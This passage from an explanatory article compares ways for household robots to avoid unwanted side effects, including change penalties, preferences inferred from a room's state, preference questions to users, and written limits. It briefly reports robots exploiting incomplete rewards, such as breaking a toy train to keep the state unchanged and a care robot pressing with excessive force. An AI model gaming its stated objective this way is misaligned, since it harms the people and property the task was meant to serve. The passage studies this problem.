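Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in small simulated rooms. One followed the stated reward alone. Another was also penalized for any change from the starting state, and the last for making states unreachable. The last robot would be penalized for breaking a vase, because that makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

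| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable states | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without any instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a toy train running, task fully stated | Succeeds | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Succeeds |
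| Same, but only the door is stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that the owner never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the penalty for any change led the robot to break the toy train to keep it still, because the train's movement along its track counted as a change. Both penalties also discouraged the robot from using up a battery to keep the train running, although the owner wanted it to run. BEHAVIOR's disarrangement metric also has difficulty telling wanted changes from unwanted ones.

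The inference did better because it distinguished changes the owner seemed to want from other changes. In the apple test, the basket held two apples when the robot arrived but had held none earlier. Without any stated reward, the robot inferred that the owner wanted apples in the basket, so it picked more.

The method failed in the last test because the owner's shortest route never went near the vase. The intact vase was therefore no evidence that the owner cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to a different goal. This happened when the robot knew where the owner had started. When the robot didn't know this, it also considered routes that would have broken the vase, so the intact vase became evidence again.

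Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. The robot must know how its actions change the world, and a person must have coded the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases. The robot can also infer the wrong preferences, though its mistakes did no harm in these rooms. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing, and the robot partly concluded that the owner disliked batteries. By the same logic, a robot that arrives after dinner might conclude that the owner likes dirty plates on the table. Whether it cleared them anyway would depend on λ, which Shah and colleagues tuned for each method. A designer with no true reward to tune against would have to guess λ.

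The method also infers preferences only from lasting traces. An unscratched table is good evidence that its owner dislikes scratches, but a quiet evening or a knife carried at a safe distance leaves no trace. So the method helps most with preferences that the designer could have included in an end-state check but forgot. That is still useful, since BEHAVIOR's annotators forgot that the iron should be switched off, and a robot that found irons unplugged around the house might infer this.

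### Asking about what the teaching left out

A robot can also ask people questions, but a household will answer only so many, so the robot has to choose them well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for choosing them when the robot has already learned from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen might keep well away from the stove each time but pay little attention to how close the blade comes to people, because nobody can concentrate on everything at once.

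The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features measured at every point along its path. In a simulated kitchen, these include the distance to the stove, the distance to a person, the height below an overhead rack, and how directly the utensil points at the person. The last is a dot product, which equals 1 when the utensil points straight at the person, 0 when it is at a right angle, and −1 when it points directly away. Merker and colleagues used the same idea with a real arm that carries a knife through a kitchen, to measure how directly the blade points at a cat. The designer of the table-setting robot needed such a definition of "points at someone". The robot still needs the cat's location, and it needs a weight for each feature, which it tries to get from the person's answers.

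It first uses the variation in the demonstrations to estimate which features the person attended to, and a language model to judge which features have nothing to do with the task.

| Feature | What the demonstrations suggest | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stove | The person attended to it | Keep the estimate from the demonstrations |
| Distance to a person | The person neglected it | Discard the estimate and treat all weights alike |
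| Distance to a banana | Irrelevant to the task | Close to zero |

Careless demonstrations can make a robot confident in the wrong weight for a neglected feature, and it would then use its early questions to correct the mistake. Discarding the estimate can avoid this, though it may look wasteful.

Each question shows two paths and asks which the person prefers. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the paths, the model assumes that the person picks A with probability

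exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The person chooses the better path 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. The robot asks about the pair of paths whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. That uncertainty is now concentrated in the neglected features, so the two paths tend to differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

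In simulation, Merker and colleagues took the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them under the true reward. By this measure, the sorted starting belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. The robot chose among ready-made paths and did not train a policy.

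Twelve people then tried the method, answering ten questions for each of two tasks in which a simulated arm carried a mug of coffee. Both the sorted starting belief and the explanations led to better rewards, and each helped more when the other was present. The explanations also reduced the workload that participants reported. People who answered questions reported far less physical effort than another group of 12 who had corrected a robot by moving its arm (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with groups this small, that difference could be chance.

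Merker and colleagues told participants which preference to teach the robot and measured success against weights the researchers had chosen, so the study tests how well people can pass on a preference but not how well they know their own. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the sorting step could not fail. In the simulations, that step sometimes listed a well-taught feature as neglected, and the robot started out worse until the answers made up for the error.

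The explanations also had a drawback. If a person looks only at the distance between the mug and a bystander, the robot doesn't learn how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. In simulation, the robot learned the neglected feature quickly from questions with explanations, but when only one feature was neglected, the learned reward peaked early and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them. Learning from comparisons therefore moves the choice of weights from the designer to the person answering, who may find it just as hard.

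### Written limits and learned preferences

A designer can either keep the end-state check and add a few written penalties or limits, or try to learn how the household prefers the task to be done.

The patient-care robot's behaviour is a good argument for written limits. A single upper limit on force would have ruled it out, and the simulator already measured force. Almost nobody would object to such a limit, and anyone can read it and argue about the number. The fault list for the laundry robot in *ALOE* is a working example of written limits.

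Designers can add a limit to the reward as a penalty or as a condition for success. A penalty needs a carefully chosen size, as the one for scratching the table did. A condition doesn't, because a run that breaks the limit counts as a failure, but every condition makes the first success harder to find. Suppose a robot finishes 10% of its attempts, and half of those stay within the force limit. Its success rate drops to 5%, and the share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success to learn from drops from 57% to 34%. With five such limits, each met half the time and independently of the others, the success rate would be 0.3%, and only about 2.5% of the groups would contain a success. This gives designers who already struggle with sparse rewards a reason to leave such conditions out.

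One compromise is to scale a robot's credit for how it acts by how well it completes the task, as the organisers did in the 14-metric competition that Larchenko won. A robot that stands still then earns nothing for being gentle, however the metrics are weighted. The drawback is that a robot that always fails gets no feedback on how it acts.

Written limits cover only what somebody thought of, and the vase example shows how easily people forget things that have never caused trouble. A general penalty for change would cover more, but it would also discourage the robot from using a battery or clearing the plates. The robot can fill some gaps without a list of faults by inferring unstated preferences from the written reward or the state of the home, but it then needs information about where the designer tested the reward or how the owner lived.

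Learned preferences suit matters of degree, such as how much room the robot should give a person, but they depend on what the judge can see. Human ratings of completion matched the benchmark scores closely for the tabletop arm (0.78) but poorly for patient care (0.36), which the BIRD researchers attribute to quantities that are hard to see, such as contact force. People who compared video clips of the itch-scratching robot might well have preferred the clip in which it pressed with 3 kilonewtons. A vision-language model has the same problem. The BIRD researchers discovered only through human checks that theirs had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

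Safety also limits the examples that a robot can show. Merker and colleagues used simulated paths because it is dangerous to let a real arm carry out arbitrary ones. If a safety filter removes the bad paths first, the person sees only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite work in which reward models trained on such data gave too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

The raters' disagreement over naturalness suggests using written limits for some behavior and learned preferences for the rest. When nearly everyone would object to something, such as crushing force, a knife in a toddler's hands or a broken dish, a written limit is simpler and easier to check than a learned preference. When people differ, a limit that suits one home will annoy another, so asking each household a few questions makes more sense. The two cases overlap, because a limit on force still needs a number,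 and the right number is different for scratching an itch and opening a stuck jar lid.

The evidence for written limits is also currently stronger. The robot hand that learned to screw in a lightbulb trained with the same two small motion penalties for all eight of its tasks. The three methods for recovering unstated preferences have worked in small grid worlds, in a set of ready-made arm movements and with 12 participants. None of the experiments described here compared a robot trained on a long chore with recovered preferences to one trained with the end check and a short list of penalties.
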